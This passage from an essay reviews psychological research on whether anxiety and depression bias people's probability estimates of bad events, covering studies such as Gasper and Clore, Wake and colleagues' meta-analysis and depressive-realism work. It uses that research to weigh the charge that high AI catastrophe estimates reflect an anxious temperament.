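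The length of a chain also depends on things other than worry. Osleger (2012, *Can the catastrophizing interview technique be used to develop understanding*) gave the interview to 88 children aged 9 to 11 and found only limited evidence that the bigger worriers produced more steps. The relationship appeared after Osleger allowed for other influences, such as verbal ability. The kind of answer was a better clue, because the bigger worriers were more likely to give extreme or circular ones. An adult who writes long essays about AI may just be good with words, so a better test of whether the writer is catastrophizing is whether the argument moves forward or keeps returning to the same fear.

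People may also produce more steps because someone keeps asking for them. Pike and colleagues list this as a weakness of the interview. They also note that the interviewer knows who has a diagnosis and has no objective standard for how catastrophic an answer is. Writers on AI risk can face similar pressure. When a sceptic asks exactly how a computer program could kill everyone, any serious reply has to describe a sequence of events, and a critic can then hold the length of that sequence against the writer.

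### Anxiety taken as evidence

People often use their feelings to judge danger. Unease in a dark street may quickly sum up things a person has noticed but not put into words, and acting on it can be wise. But if the unease really comes from too much coffee, they mistake it for a response to the street and conclude that the street is dangerous. If anxiety raises estimates of danger this way, reminding them of the coffee should lower their estimate, because they can then discount the feeling.

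Feelings and estimates tend to change together. In *Risk Perceptions and Interpretations of Ambiguity Related to Anxiety*, Chen and Craske (1998) followed 52 first-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles, from a week before an examination until after they had their grades. Students whose anxiety had risen more by the end of the examination also became more pessimistic about things like trick questions on the next one, even after Chen and Craske controlled for trait anxiety and habitual worry. Pessimism before the examination generally did not predict who would become more anxious. These results fit the idea that feelings influence estimates, but a student who had just met several trick questions would have reason both to feel anxious and to expect more of them.

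Experiments can rule out that kind of shared cause. In *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998), Gasper and Clore tested what happens when people attribute their current anxiety to something irrelevant to the judgment. In the first of three experiments, this lowered the risk estimates of people low in trait anxiety but not those of people high in it. The people low in trait anxiety had evidently been treating the feeling as information about the risk, and stopped once they saw where it came from.

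A second experiment suggested why. Pointing out an irrelevant source for a feeling reduced its influence only when the feeling was out of character. Someone who is rarely anxious sees the anxiety as odd and in need of explanation, so they readily accept that the coffee caused it. Someone who is anxious most of the time sees it as a normal response to the world, so they go on trusting it. By the same reasoning, a habitually relaxed person may go on trusting a feeling of calm that has nothing to do with how safe they are.

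So far this supports the critics, because it describes how an anxious temperament could keep estimates high even when people have good reason to set their feelings aside. The third experiment suggests that this effect can be weakened. Gasper and Clore varied whether participants assumed that they should judge by facts or by feelings. When participants assumed that they should judge by facts, pointing out an irrelevant source of their mood reduced its effect, whatever their level of trait anxiety. People who estimate AI risk by setting out arguments and assigning numbers presumably believe that they should go by facts. That belief alone would not protect them, since participants in the experiment also had to have an irrelevant source of their feelings pointed out to them.

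If a person's estimate falls when someone points out an unrelated cause of their anxiety, that is good evidence that anxiety had been raising the estimate through this mechanism. An estimate that doesn't change is much weaker evidence against the mechanism, particularly in anxious people, because it may rest on arguments or on a feeling the person still trusts. A researcher could narrow this down by first asking participants to judge on facts alone, and only then pointing out that a bad night's sleep or a coming deadline might be making them anxious. The method has a more basic limit when the anxiety is about AI. If people are anxious because they have concluded that AI may kill them, their anxiety has no unrelated cause to point out.

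## Pooled studies: how large the effect is, and how much of it belongs to depression

The charge depends on temperament having a large effect, but most of the studies of patients and worriers are too small to measure that effect precisely. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study of forty people could easily find 0.4, or no correlation, by chance. A meta-analysis reduces the influence of chance by averaging the results of many studies.

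Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results from 68 separate groups of participants, totaling 9,544 people. They converted each result to a correlation and counted it as positive if more fearful or anxious people avoided risks or judged them to be greater. The average correlation was 0.22, so fear and the response to risk shared about 5% of their variation. If both followed a bell curve, about 57 of every hundred people with above-average anxiety would also be above average in wariness of risk, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

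### What the average combines

More than half of the results come from decisions rather than estimates. In a typical task, people choose between a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $20. The experimenter tells them the odds, so an anxious person who takes the certain $10 isn't overestimating anything. The rest come from judgments of how likely a bad event is or how bad it would be. Wake and colleagues also combined experiments that frightened people for a few minutes with studies of lasting anxiety. The table divides the 136 results first by task and then by type of fear.

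| | Average across results | Average across groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Risky decisions | 0.19 (73 results) | 0.21 (44 groups) |
| Estimates of how likely an event is | 0.17 (43) | 0.22 (19) |
| Estimates of how good or bad it would be | 0.18 (20) | 0.23 (5) |
| Fear produced by the experimenter | 0.15 (52) | 0.16 (28) |
| Lasting anxiety, no diagnosis | 0.16 (65) | 0.16 (30) |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.33 (19) | 0.30 (10) |

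The second row is the closest to an AI catastrophe estimate. Its two figures differ because some groups of people supplied several results, and the groups that supplied the most tended to show weaker effects. The shared variation is about 3% for the lower figure and 5% for the higher one.

The correlation in the last row, 0.33 for people with anxiety disorders, is about twice as large as for other anxious people, which seems more favorable to the critics. But the correlations in the patient studies ranged from −0.15 to 0.84, and the two highest came from decision tasks with tangible rewards. In 1994, Nesse and Klaas asked anxious patients to judge risks and found a correlation of zero. Wake and colleagues give no separate average for patients' estimates of likelihood, so 0.33 doesn't show how much an anxiety disorder raises those estimates.

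The meta-analysis is in one respect more relevant to the charge than the research on phobias. Wake and colleagues left out studies that asked only whether people feared a particular thing, such as terrorism or cancer, and concentrated on fear unrelated to the risk in question. That is roughly what critics mean by an anxious temperament, and the fearful fliers' estimates of air disasters would be a poor guide to it. The meta-analysis also doesn't include the work of Butler and Mathews or of Foa and her colleagues, so it is largely separate evidence.

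### Disagreement between studies, and studies nobody published

Wake and colleagues used a statistic called Q to measure how much the 136 results varied around their average. Q adds up how far each result lies from the average, after allowing for the size of the study. It would be around 135 if all the results reflected one true correlation and differed only by chance, but it was 1,211. The correlations ranged from −0.52, where more anxious people took more risks, to 0.84.

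Much of this disagreement concerns decisions, for which results varied more widely (a standard deviation of 0.27) than they did for estimates (0.12). The small link between anxiety and estimates of risk is therefore fairly consistent by the standards of this literature. Studies whose groups differed most in how afraid they were did not find larger effects. This is awkward for the critics, because if fear simply pushed estimates up, more fear should push them further. But the studies also differed in many other ways, which could have hidden such a pattern.

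Researchers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, which would make the published average too high. To check for this, Wake and colleagues calculated that it would take 10,264 unpublished studies with no effect to make the average statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also checked whether the statistically significant results had only barely passed the threshold, as many would if researchers had tried one analysis after another until something passed. Most were well inside it. And 51 of the results in the expected direction were not significant, so weak findings do get published.

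These checks are good evidence that the effect exists but much weaker evidence about its size, because including the missing studies could lower the average a lot without bringing it to zero. For instance, adding fifty unpublished results of zero would lower a simple average of 0.22 to about 0.16.

*Interpretation Biases in Anxiety* found a similar figure for a related habit, seeing a threat in something ambiguous, as the employee does with the manager's "can we talk tomorrow?". Across 295 samples, anxious people did this more readily than calm people by about half a standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.23 if the two groups are the same size. The difference was no larger in patients than in other anxious people, but it was larger when the material matched the person's disorder.

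### Larger correlations from a questionnaire about everyday life

Booth and colleagues found much stronger links than this with the short questionnaire they developed in Istanbul. It lists 12 bad events and 12 good ones, and respondents choose one of seven phrases for each, from "Would never happen to me" through "Might happen, might not" to "Would definitely happen to me". The team scores the phrases from 1 to 7 and subtracts the average for good events from the average for bad ones, so a higher score means a gloomier view of one's own future.

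They first calculated the scores for the 228 students whose answers they had used to choose the events, then for a new group of 170, most of whom answered again about four weeks later. The table shows the correlations with symptoms, with the shared variation in brackets.

| Group | Anxious symptoms | Depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.44 (19%) | 0.66 (44%) |
| Second group | 0.34 (12%) | 0.59 (35%) |
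| Second group, four weeks later | 0.28 (8%) | 0.51 (26%) |

The second group gives the fairer test because its answers played no part in choosing the events. Its correlations with anxiety are not far above those in the meta-analysis, and with fewer than 170 people they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.34 runs from 0.19 to 0.46. The anxiety questionnaire also covered symptoms over the past week, so the correlations are with recent anxiety rather than a lasting disposition. The students' expectations were very stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two occasions.

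Many of the bad events are social failures, such as "People will find you boring", "You will feel stupid while talking to others" and "You will be criticised for poor performance". None of these is a physical danger or would affect anyone but the respondent, so the questionnaire is not much like a question about the fate of humanity. Booth and colleagues acknowledge the large share of social events, which they kept because those events performed best in their first group. Wealthy young students may worry more about embarrassment than about crime or illness.

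Some of the predictions are also hard to tell apart from symptoms. The good events include having lots of energy and enthusiasm, and the bad ones include feeling inferior to others. Depression often takes away energy and self-respect, so a depressed student who expects to feel tired and inferior may be describing the present and reasonably assuming it will continue. To that extent, the questionnaire and the depression scale measure the same thing, which raises the correlation between them.

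All of these measures also rely on self-report. People who tend to choose the gloomier answer will do so on every questionnaire, so their scores will correlate even if they have no unusual beliefs about the future. Booth and Sharma (2020), in *Attentional Control and Estimation of the Probability of Positive and Negative Events*, tested this by asking 185 British students about a typical classmate called Sam as well as about themselves. The more anxious and depressed students were gloomier about their own futures but not about Sam's. A habit of choosing gloomy answers should have affected both. The result also counts against the idea that anxious people see the world as more dangerous for everyone.

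Booth, Gönül and colleagues (2025) pointed out that all earlier demonstrations of the bias had relied on explicit estimates. In *A Behavioural Test of Depression-Related Probability Bias*, they instead timed how quickly people responded to sentences about events that might happen, testing 112 Turkish students and then 117 members of online groups for people with depression or anxiety. More depressed participants responded relatively quickly to sentences about bad events and slowly to sentences about good ones, though the difference was only marginal among the students. The researchers had predicted that this difference would depend on how probable the sentence made the event, but it did not. The more depressed participants may just have been more used to gloomy subjects. The researchers concluded that they had not convincingly demonstrated the bias.

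### Whether anxiety is standing in for depression

Depression has a stronger correlation than anxiety in every row of the Istanbul results. Because anxious people are often also depressed, anxiety might correlate with gloomy expectations only because depression does. Similarly, coffee drinkers could have more lung cancer than other people only because more of them smoke. To rule that out, researchers would compare coffee drinkers with people who don't drink coffee but smoke the same amount.

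Booth and Sharma made the equivalent comparison statistically, estimating how much trait anxiety and depression each added to the prediction of a student's expectations after allowing for the other. On a scale where zero means no added contribution, trait anxiety scored 0.44 and depression 0.18 among 238 students. In the group that also answered about Sam, trait anxiety scored 0.27 and depression 0.35. Both contributed each time, and together they accounted for about a third of the variation in expectations. The change in order suggests that the two overlap too much for samples of this size to separate their contributions reliably. Earlier research doesn't settle the question either. Booth and Sharma cite studies by Stöber in 1997 and Mitte in 2007 as supporting the link with trait anxiety but as exceptions to the link with depression.

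Anxiety might also raise estimates of bad outcomes through repetitive negative thinking, which includes worrying about what may happen and brooding over what already has. Going over a misfortune repeatedly may make it seem more likely, as it may for chronic worriers. If this were the whole explanation, an anxious person who rarely dwelt on misfortunes would rate them no more likely than a calm person who dwelt on them just as rarely.

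*Probability, cost, and interpretation biases' relationships with depressive and anxious symptom severity* (Booth, Mackintosh and Hasşerbetçi, 2024) reports three studies across two languages and cultures. Repetitive negative thinking accounted for the whole link between people's symptoms and how bad they thought events would be, but not for the whole link with how likely they thought events were. A direct link between likelihood estimates and depressive symptoms remained in all three studies, and one with anxious symptoms remained in two. Booth and colleagues' 2026 paper describes the link with anxiety as seemingly indirect, which is too strong given that a direct link remained in two of the three studies. The safer reading is that the link with depression is more dependable and that repetitive thinking explains part of the link with anxiety.

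This matters for the charge because anxiety and depression predict different things about someone with a high AI catastrophe estimate. In the first Istanbul group, students with more depressive symptoms rated good events as much less likely (a correlation of −0.55), but the link with anxious symptoms was weaker (−0.26). If depression lay behind high estimates, the same people should also doubt that AI will cure diseases or make anyone richer. A researcher would have to ask what they expect if no catastrophe happens, since extinction would rule out those benefits anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares describe themselves as enthusiastic about nuclear power and biotechnology. Self-description is limited evidence, but this counts more against depression than against anxiety.

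Other dispositions are at least as closely related to people's expectations as anxiety is. In the second Istanbul group, the score for gloomy expectations correlated at 0.62 with hopelessness and −0.63 with general optimism, against 0.34 with anxious symptoms. That is partly because questionnaires about hope and optimism also include questions about what people expect of the future. The ability to control one's attention is a less obvious influence. Across four studies with 857 students, Booth and Sharma found that those with less control expected worse futures. The correlation between control and gloom was about −0.38, and the link remained after they allowed for trait anxiety and depression.

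### What the trait anxiety questionnaire measures

Separating the effect of anxiety from that of depression is even harder because the most widely cited measure of trait anxiety, the trait half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, also measures depression to a considerable degree. That half has 20 statements about how people generally feel. *What Lies Beneath Trait-Anxiety?* describes research that sorted them into an anxiety cluster of seven, which includes feeling nervous and restless, and a depression cluster of 13, which includes "I feel like a failure".

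Knowles and Olatunji (2020), in *Specificity of Trait Anxiety in Anxiety and Depression*, pooled 388 studies with about 31,000 participants and found that scores on the trait anxiety questionnaire correlated at 0.61 with depressive symptoms and 0.59 with anxious symptoms. People with depressive disorders scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than people with anxiety disorders. Knowles and Olatunji suggested that "trait anxiety" may be the wrong name for what the questionnaire measures, and proposed treating it as a measure of negative feeling in general. Some researchers have adopted the proposal. For example, *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* used the questionnaire but interpreted the scores as "nonspecific negative affect".

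A study that finds a link between this questionnaire and estimates of danger may therefore attribute an effect of depression to anxiety. Booth and Sharma controlled for depression with a separate scale, which may not remove all of its effect. However, they got very similar results when they gave their students another anxiety questionnaire, which asks about symptoms such as nervousness and feelings of choking, so anxiety probably has some effect of its own. This problem does not affect the correlations in the Istanbul table, because that team used a different anxiety questionnaire.

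The questionnaire seems to measure something close to neuroticism, which is a bigger problem for critics who blame anxiety in particular than for those who blame neuroticism, as the commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's study did. A test of the narrower charge on people who forecast AI risk should use a different questionnaire and also measure depression. *Dimensionality and Measurement Invariance of the State-Trait Inventory* (Tindall, Curtis and Locke, 2021) found in a sample of 1,064 people that a newer questionnaire, which separates anxious thoughts from physical symptoms, distinguished anxiety from other negative feelings better than the older one did. Its questions about physical symptoms overlapped least with depression.

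### Estimates in words and estimates in numbers

Booth and colleagues kept numbers out of the Istanbul questionnaire because of evidence that numerical answers weaken probability bias. That evidence comes from only two studies, one by Nesse and Klaas and one by Mitte. Nesse and Klaas gave a questionnaire about various risks to patients with anxiety disorders and to people who were not anxious, and the patients' estimates were no more distorted. But the study was small, and the lack of a difference could have many causes. Mitte's study is more informative because Booth and Sharma also cite it for the link with trait anxiety, so the bias was evidently there to be weakened. Even so, two studies are a poor basis for estimating how much numerical answers weaken it, and Wake and colleagues' meta-analysis did not compare verbal with numerical answers.

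Answering in numbers doesn't remove the effect when people are judging the thing they fear, since the claustrophobic patients and the fearful fliers both answered in percentages. If it protects anyone from the effect, it may be people whose anxiety is unrelated to the question.

Booth and colleagues suggest that numbers may lead people to approach the task more analytically. That would fit Gasper and Clore's finding that people can discount an irrelevant mood more easily when they assume they should judge by facts. If so, mood may have less influence on numerical estimates of AI catastrophe when people reach them by working through the steps. An estimate would still reflect the feeling if someone first felt that catastrophe was "quite likely" and then picked 70% to match.

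Another possibility is that anxious and calm people use words differently. Two students who both think they have a 40% chance of failing an exam might describe it differently, one saying that they might fail and the other that they might not. A verbal scale would then record a difference in phrasing as a difference in belief, and the numerical answers would be more trustworthy.

Asking for numbers might also weaken the correlation by adding noise. Many people are unused to percentages, and some say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Such answers lower the correlation even if anxiety's effect on people's beliefs is unchanged. Practised forecasters should produce less of this noise, so a real effect of anxiety would be easier to detect in their estimates than in the general public's.

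## Anxious predictions checked against what happened

To find out whether anxious or calm people's estimates are accurate, researchers have to record predictions and wait to see what happens, or set the odds themselves. Comparing the two groups' estimates isn't enough, because both groups could be right if anxious people really do have more go wrong in their lives.

### Worries that did not come true

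LaFreniere and Newman (2020), in *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, studied 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder who were using a "worry outcome journal", a treatment that has patients compare their worries with what happens. For ten days the participants wrote down their worries when prompted, and each night they reviewed the entries online. They tracked the outcomes over 30 days, and independent raters coded the records. Of the worries, 91.4% did not come true. The most common result for a single participant was that none of their worries came true.

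It is tempting to conclude that the patients were wrong nine times out of ten. But people often worry about things they consider unlikely. A parent can lie awake over a child's fever while believing that the chance of anything serious is one in a hundred, and if the child is fine by morning, the parent's estimate was not wrong. Whether worriers overestimate depends on the probabilities they had in mind. Suppose three people each record 100 worries, and nine of each person's worries come true:

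| Chance the person gave each worry | Worries that should come true | Worries that did | The estimates were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 9 | too low |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | about right |
| 50% | 50 | 9 | far too high |

All three saw 91% of their worries come to nothing, but the first is too optimistic and the second is well calibrated. Seeing 100% of worries come to nothing is no more informative. Someone who records seven unrelated worries, each with a 9% chance of coming true, has about an even chance of seeing none of them happen.

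LaFreniere and Newman also asked their patients how likely they thought their worries were to come true. On average, the patients' estimates were much higher than the share that did, which was about 9%. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that anxiety can make estimates too high.

The study had no comparison group, so it is harder to tell how much of the error comes from anxiety. Calm people may also overestimate the chance of whatever is worrying them. People tend to write down the misfortunes that seem likely to them, so anyone's list of worries will contain more overestimates than underestimates. A fairer test would ask anxious and calm people about the same events, including ones they don't worry about.

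Worrying can also prevent the thing a person worries about. A student who sees a 40% chance of failing an exam may study hard and pass. The 40% may have been a fair estimate if the student had not studied more, but it will count as an overestimate. This could affect worriers more than most people, since Davey and colleagues found that, among equally anxious students, those who worried more were more likely to tackle a stressful problem directly.

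Participants whose worries came true less often had fewer symptoms after the treatment and improved more during it. LaFreniere and Newman suggest that seeing false expectations disproved helps people recover. But participants whose worries came true more often also had a worse month, which is a reason to stay anxious. Patients may also take comfort from seeing that most of their worries did not come true, even if their probability estimates were right, so the improvement is not further evidence of poor calibration.

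### Depressed people's forecasts of ordinary events

Depression researchers have run the fairer test. For *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events* (2006), Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis used internet announcements to recruit 153 people whose depressive symptoms ranged from few to severe. Participants all estimated the probability of the same 40 events happening to them in the next 30 days, then reported which had happened.

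Participants with many symptoms were too pessimistic. Those with few symptoms were somewhat too optimistic, though this could be chance, and those with mild symptoms showed no consistent bias. Depressive realism would predict the result for mild symptoms, but the result for severe symptoms suggests that judgments become too pessimistic as depression deepens. The link between symptoms and pessimism may not hold for everyone. *Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms* (2007), an Ohio State University thesis, repeated the test and found the link among women but not among men.

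Pessimism can mean expecting too few good events or too many bad ones, and only the second resembles a high estimate of AI catastrophe risk. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study by Joseph Maffly-Kipp, Daniel Strunk and two colleagues that looked at the two separately. The team recruited 372 adults with either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms. Participants estimated the percentage chance of each of 20 good events, such as taking a leisure trip, and 20 bad ones, such as getting a headache. They did this three times, a month apart, and reported each time which events had happened in the previous month.

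People with many symptoms underestimated how often good things would happen to them, while people with few symptoms overestimated it. Clear pessimism appeared only in forecasts of good events. People with more symptoms forecast bad events less accurately, but Dolan does not report that they consistently guessed too high. Strunk and colleagues had also found that people with more symptoms were less precise about bad events.

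Forecasts can be imprecise without being biased up or down. Suppose ten events each have a 30% chance of happening, and someone gives five of them 10% and the other five 50%. Each forecast is off by 20 percentage points, but they still average 30%. If depressed people's forecasts of bad events are mostly imprecise in this way, depression should do more to make their estimates of AI catastrophe erratic than to raise them.

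With rare events, though, imprecision can push estimates up. If the true chance of something is 2%, a forecaster can be too low by at most two percentage points but too high by as many as 98. People who are unsure also tend to give answers closer to the middle of the scale, which raises their estimates of a rare disaster. Cheerful people who are unsure could therefore greatly overestimate its chance. A researcher who found that depressed people gave higher probabilities of extinction would have to check whether they also gave probabilities closer to the middle for very likely events. If they did, the cause could be imprecision rather than gloom.

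### How much of a gloomy forecast is accurate

Depressed people may expect to feel worse than other people because they will in fact feel worse. In *Future expectations in clinical depression*, Zetsche, Bürkner and Renneberg (2019) asked 30 people in a major depressive episode and 37 healthy people how sad and how happy they expected to feel, on average, over the next four days. A phone then prompted them five times a day to record how they felt at that moment. After the four days, they reported how they remembered feeling. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

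| | Expected | Recorded at the time | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, depressed group | 3.27 | 2.60 | 3.47 |
| Sadness, healthy group | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| Happiness, depressed group | 1.92 | 2.28 | 1.97 |
| Happiness, healthy group | 3.55 | 3.32 | 3.55 |

The depressed group expected more sadness and less happiness than they later recorded, while the healthy group's expectations were close to what they recorded. But about two-thirds of the gap in expected sadness between the two groups was accurate. The depressed group expected to be 1.89 points sadder than the healthy group expected to be, and they were 1.30 points sadder. The share for happiness was nearly the same. Researchers who compare only expectations, as most of the studies of patients and students did, cannot tell the accurate part of the gap from the error.

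The last column shows that depressed participants remembered more sadness than they had recorded, which is a problem for studies that rely on memory to find out what happened. If Zetsche and colleagues had compared expectations with memories, the depressed group would have seemed to slightly underestimate how sad they would be. The two studies of life events relied on participants' reports afterwards, so if depressed people remember their months as worse than they were, both studies may have understated how pessimistic depressed participants' predictions were. But people probably remember whether they took a trip more reliably than how sad they felt on a given day, so the distortion may be small.

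People with anxiety disorders can also overestimate how afraid they will be. In exposure therapy, patients enter the situations they avoid. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* reports that patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave) expected to be more frightened in their first session than they were. Their predictions did not become more accurate with more exposures.

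That mistake may come more from the disorder than from the temperament. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* reports that people high in neuroticism were no worse than others at predicting how satisfied they would feel after various life events. In any case, predicting how frightened or sad an event would make someone feel is closer to estimating how bad the event would be than how likely it is.

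### Tasks in which the researchers set the odds

In a laboratory, researchers can set the chance of an event in advance and compare each person's estimate with it. They can't do this for everyday events such as a row with a partner, because nobody knows the true chance that a particular person will have one this month.

Zika, Wiech and colleagues (2023), in *Trait anxiety is associated with hidden state inference during aversive reversal learning*, compared people's predictions of painful electric shocks with what happened. On each trial, 89 healthy adults saw one of three abstract images and moved a slider between 0% and 100% to show how likely they thought a shock was, then either received one or didn't. One image always had a high chance of a shock and another always had a low chance, for example 75% and 25%. The third switched between high and low about every 15 trials. The images gave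 no clue to the odds, so participants had to learn them from experience.

The more anxious participants gave higher figures for the dangerous image and lower ones for the safe image, so they distinguished danger from safety more sharply. If anxiety simply raised estimates of bad events, they should have given higher figures for every image. When Zika and colleagues split the participants into a more anxious and a less anxious half, the less anxious half made the significant errors, all towards the middle of the scale. In the 75/25 version, they rated the dangerous image too low and the safe one too high. The more anxious half made no significant errors about either image, though this does not prove that their estimates were exactly right.

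The image that switched produced the largest errors. Even after participants had ten trials to notice that it had become safer, the less anxious half overestimated the chance of a shock by about 24 percentage points, compared with 14 for the more anxious half. When it was dangerous, both halves underestimated the chance by about five points. Zika and colleagues think that anxious people are quicker to treat safe and dangerous periods as separate situations, while others adjust their expectations gradually.

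This is the most direct evidence in the section on how trait anxiety affects numerical estimates, and it goes against the critics. But participants repeatedly learned within seconds whether a shock was coming, so they had little chance to rehearse worries or imagine elaborate stories about what might go wrong. The participants were also healthy, and the more anxious half included anyone above the middle of the group, many of whom were presumably not very anxious.

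Notebaert, Masschelein and colleagues, in *To risk or not to risk*, studied how anxious people respond to danger. They gave a trait anxiety questionnaire to 1,134 psychology students in Australia and recruited 39 from the top third of scores and 37 from the bottom third. On each trial, a student might hear a burst of noise through headphones. The shade of one colored rectangle showed how likely the burst was, from 20% to 100%, and the shade of another showed how loud it would be, from 60 to 100 decibels. Students could spend a virtual coin to cancel the noise, but then had no coin for the next two trials.

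The coin was best spent on bursts that were both likely and loud. The more anxious students matched their spending more closely to the overall danger, using the coin less often than calm students when the danger was smallest and more often when it was greatest. Someone who treated every threat as serious would have spent it at the first opportunity and had no protection when a worse burst came. Notebaert and colleagues call this closer fit between precautions and danger better calibration, but they did not ask the students to state any probabilities.

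The advantage was small and somewhat uncertain. When a burst became both likelier and louder, the chance of spending the coin rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This extra rise averaged 3.5 percentage points among the anxious students and 2.5 among the calm ones. Adjusted for age and gender, the difference was 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.9. Anxious students also responded more strongly than calm ones to loudness, but no more strongly to likelihood. Anxiety therefore seems to have affected how bad they thought a burst would be, not how likely they thought it was.

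On some trials, a scrambled pattern hid the likelihood or the loudness of the noise. Trait anxiety made no clear difference to how readily students spent the coin on these trials, though it should have if anxious people assume the worst when the odds are unknown. Students in general acted as though the hidden values were lower than average. AI risk also involves unknown odds, but not a familiar noise that a person has already heard dozens of times. Notebaert and colleagues caution that people with anxiety disorders might do worse than their students, and that the anxious students' advantage could even reverse.

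### Events that are personal, frequent and soon over

The predictions in these studies could be checked because each concerned something that might happen to the person making it, most of the events were common, and all of them resolved within a few weeks. Predictions of disasters, even ones well short of extinction, would be much harder to check. Suppose someone gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 5% chance of happening this year. Even if every estimate were exactly right, there would be about a 36% chance that none of them happened, so a year without any would not show that the estimates were too high.

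The results could apply to AI in opposite ways. Patients with generalized anxiety disorder overestimated how likely their everyday worries were to come true, despite years of experience that could have corrected them. They might overestimate a danger with no track record by even more, because no outcomes would have corrected their estimates. But Booth and Sharma found that anxious students were more pessimistic about their own futures and not about a classmate's. If anxious people exaggerate mainly the dangers to themselves, they might exaggerate less, or not at all, when estimating what a technology will do to everyone. Researchers could test this by asking anxious and calm people to forecast the same public events, such as recessions and epidemics, and scoring both groups on hundreds of questions over several years.

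## Depressive realism and the optimism of people who are not anxious

Anxious people's higher estimates could be closer to the truth if calm people are too optimistic, but slight over-optimism would not be enough. If a calm person puts the chance of a bad outcome at 10% and an anxious person puts it at 30%, the anxious person is closer only if the true chance is above 20%, the midpoint.

Research on depressive realism and optimism bias suggests that people in good spirits may be less accurate than they seem. Depressive realism is the hypothesis that mildly depressed people judge some matters more accurately than people who are not depressed. Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself than the evidence warrants. Research on both has dealt with depression much more than with anxiety.

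### The button and the green light

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave depressed and non-depressed students a button and a green light. On each trial, a student chose whether to press the button, and the light then came on or stayed off. After a series of trials, the student estimated how much control they had over the light.

The right answer depends on the difference between how often the light comes on after a press and how often it comes on without one. The student has a good deal of control if the light comes on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time otherwise, but none if it comes on 75% of the time either way. Even in the second case, a student who keeps pressing will see the light come on three times out of four, and may well conclude that the button controls it.

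Depressed students were surprisingly accurate in judging how much control they had over a light in all four of Alloy and Abramson's experiments. The other students overestimated their control when they had none but the light came on often, or when they wanted the outcome. They underestimated it when they controlled an outcome they didn't want. The amount of control varied from problem to problem, so the depressed students can't have done well by always answering "none".

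Judging control and forecasting misfortune are different tasks, so someone can be right that a button does nothing and still overestimate their chance of losing their job. The two judgments may be connected, though, since people who overestimate their control over a danger will probably underestimate the danger.

Later research has made the effect look very small. In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an overall advantage for depressed people of 0.07 standard deviations. Both groups' judgments were too positive, by 0.14 standard deviations for depressed people and 0.29 for the others. The advantage was only 0.03 in studies that compared people's judgments with an objective standard, and 0.15 in studies without one, which are less able to show who was right.

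*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea again in two samples, using measures of accuracy developed since the original experiments. In the first sample, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, according to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*. In the second, symptoms did not predict any particular bias. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings. She also said that depressive realism was only ever supposed to occur under certain conditions, and that the claim that depressed people see the world more accurately was too broad.

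*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), the largest review, combined 151 samples totaling 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate overall, by 0.09 standard deviations. Depressive realism was more likely in tasks that involved control, required complex analysis or concerned the participants themselves. Distorted judgment was more likely in severe depression, in simpler tasks, and in tasks that concerned other things or involved ambiguous social information. Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has features of both groups, because the question is complex but isn't mainly about the person answering it. Distortion was also more common in studies that did not mention depressive realism, so researchers' expectations may have influenced which tasks they chose or what they reported.

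An average effect this close to zero gives little support to the idea that gloomy people are better judges, and hardly more to the idea that they are much worse.

### Learning from good news and bad news

Optimism bias matters more to the argument about anxiety because it directly concerns how likely people think bad events are. The older evidence for it came from comparing people's estimates of their own chances with their estimates for people in general, a method Neil Weinstein introduced in 1980, according to *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* (Marks and Baines, 2017). Healthy people usually expect fewer bad things and more good things than the average person gets.

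In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed that simulated people without any bias would also give answers that look optimistic. Suppose a disease will strike five people in a hundred and everyone knows who they are. The other ninety-five would truthfully say that their risk is below average, and their answers to a survey would make the population look optimistic.

In the same year, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan introduced a task that did not depend on such comparisons. A participant estimates the chance that a misfortune, such as a robbery, will happen to them in their lifetime. They then see the average rate for people in similar circumstances, and later estimate their own chance again. Someone who first says 40%, learns that the average is 30% and then says 32% has moved eight points towards the average.

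The researchers repeat this with dozens of misfortunes, counting the average as good news if it is lower than the participant's first estimate and bad news if it is higher. Sharot and her colleagues found that healthy people lowered their estimates after good news more than they raised them after bad news, and proposed that this keeps people optimistic.

In 2014 Korn and colleagues gave the task to people with major depressive disorder. The patients responded about equally to good and bad news, while healthy participants again responded more to good news. Garrett, Sharot and colleagues (2014), in *Losing the rose tinted glasses*, also found that depressed patients responded evenly. On this account, healthy people have a bias that depression removes, and anxiety might remove it too.

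### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the pattern is a statistical artifact, and that no robust test of optimistic updating yet existed. Part of the problem is that most misfortunes are fairly uncommon. Suppose the average rate of some misfortune is 20%, and people guess at random between 0% and 100% before moving halfway to the figure they see. On average, those who guessed too low are wrong by 10 points, so they get bad news and move up by five. Those who guessed too high are wrong by 40 points, so they get good news and move down by 20. Both groups respond to the news in the same way, but people seem to care four times as much about good news.

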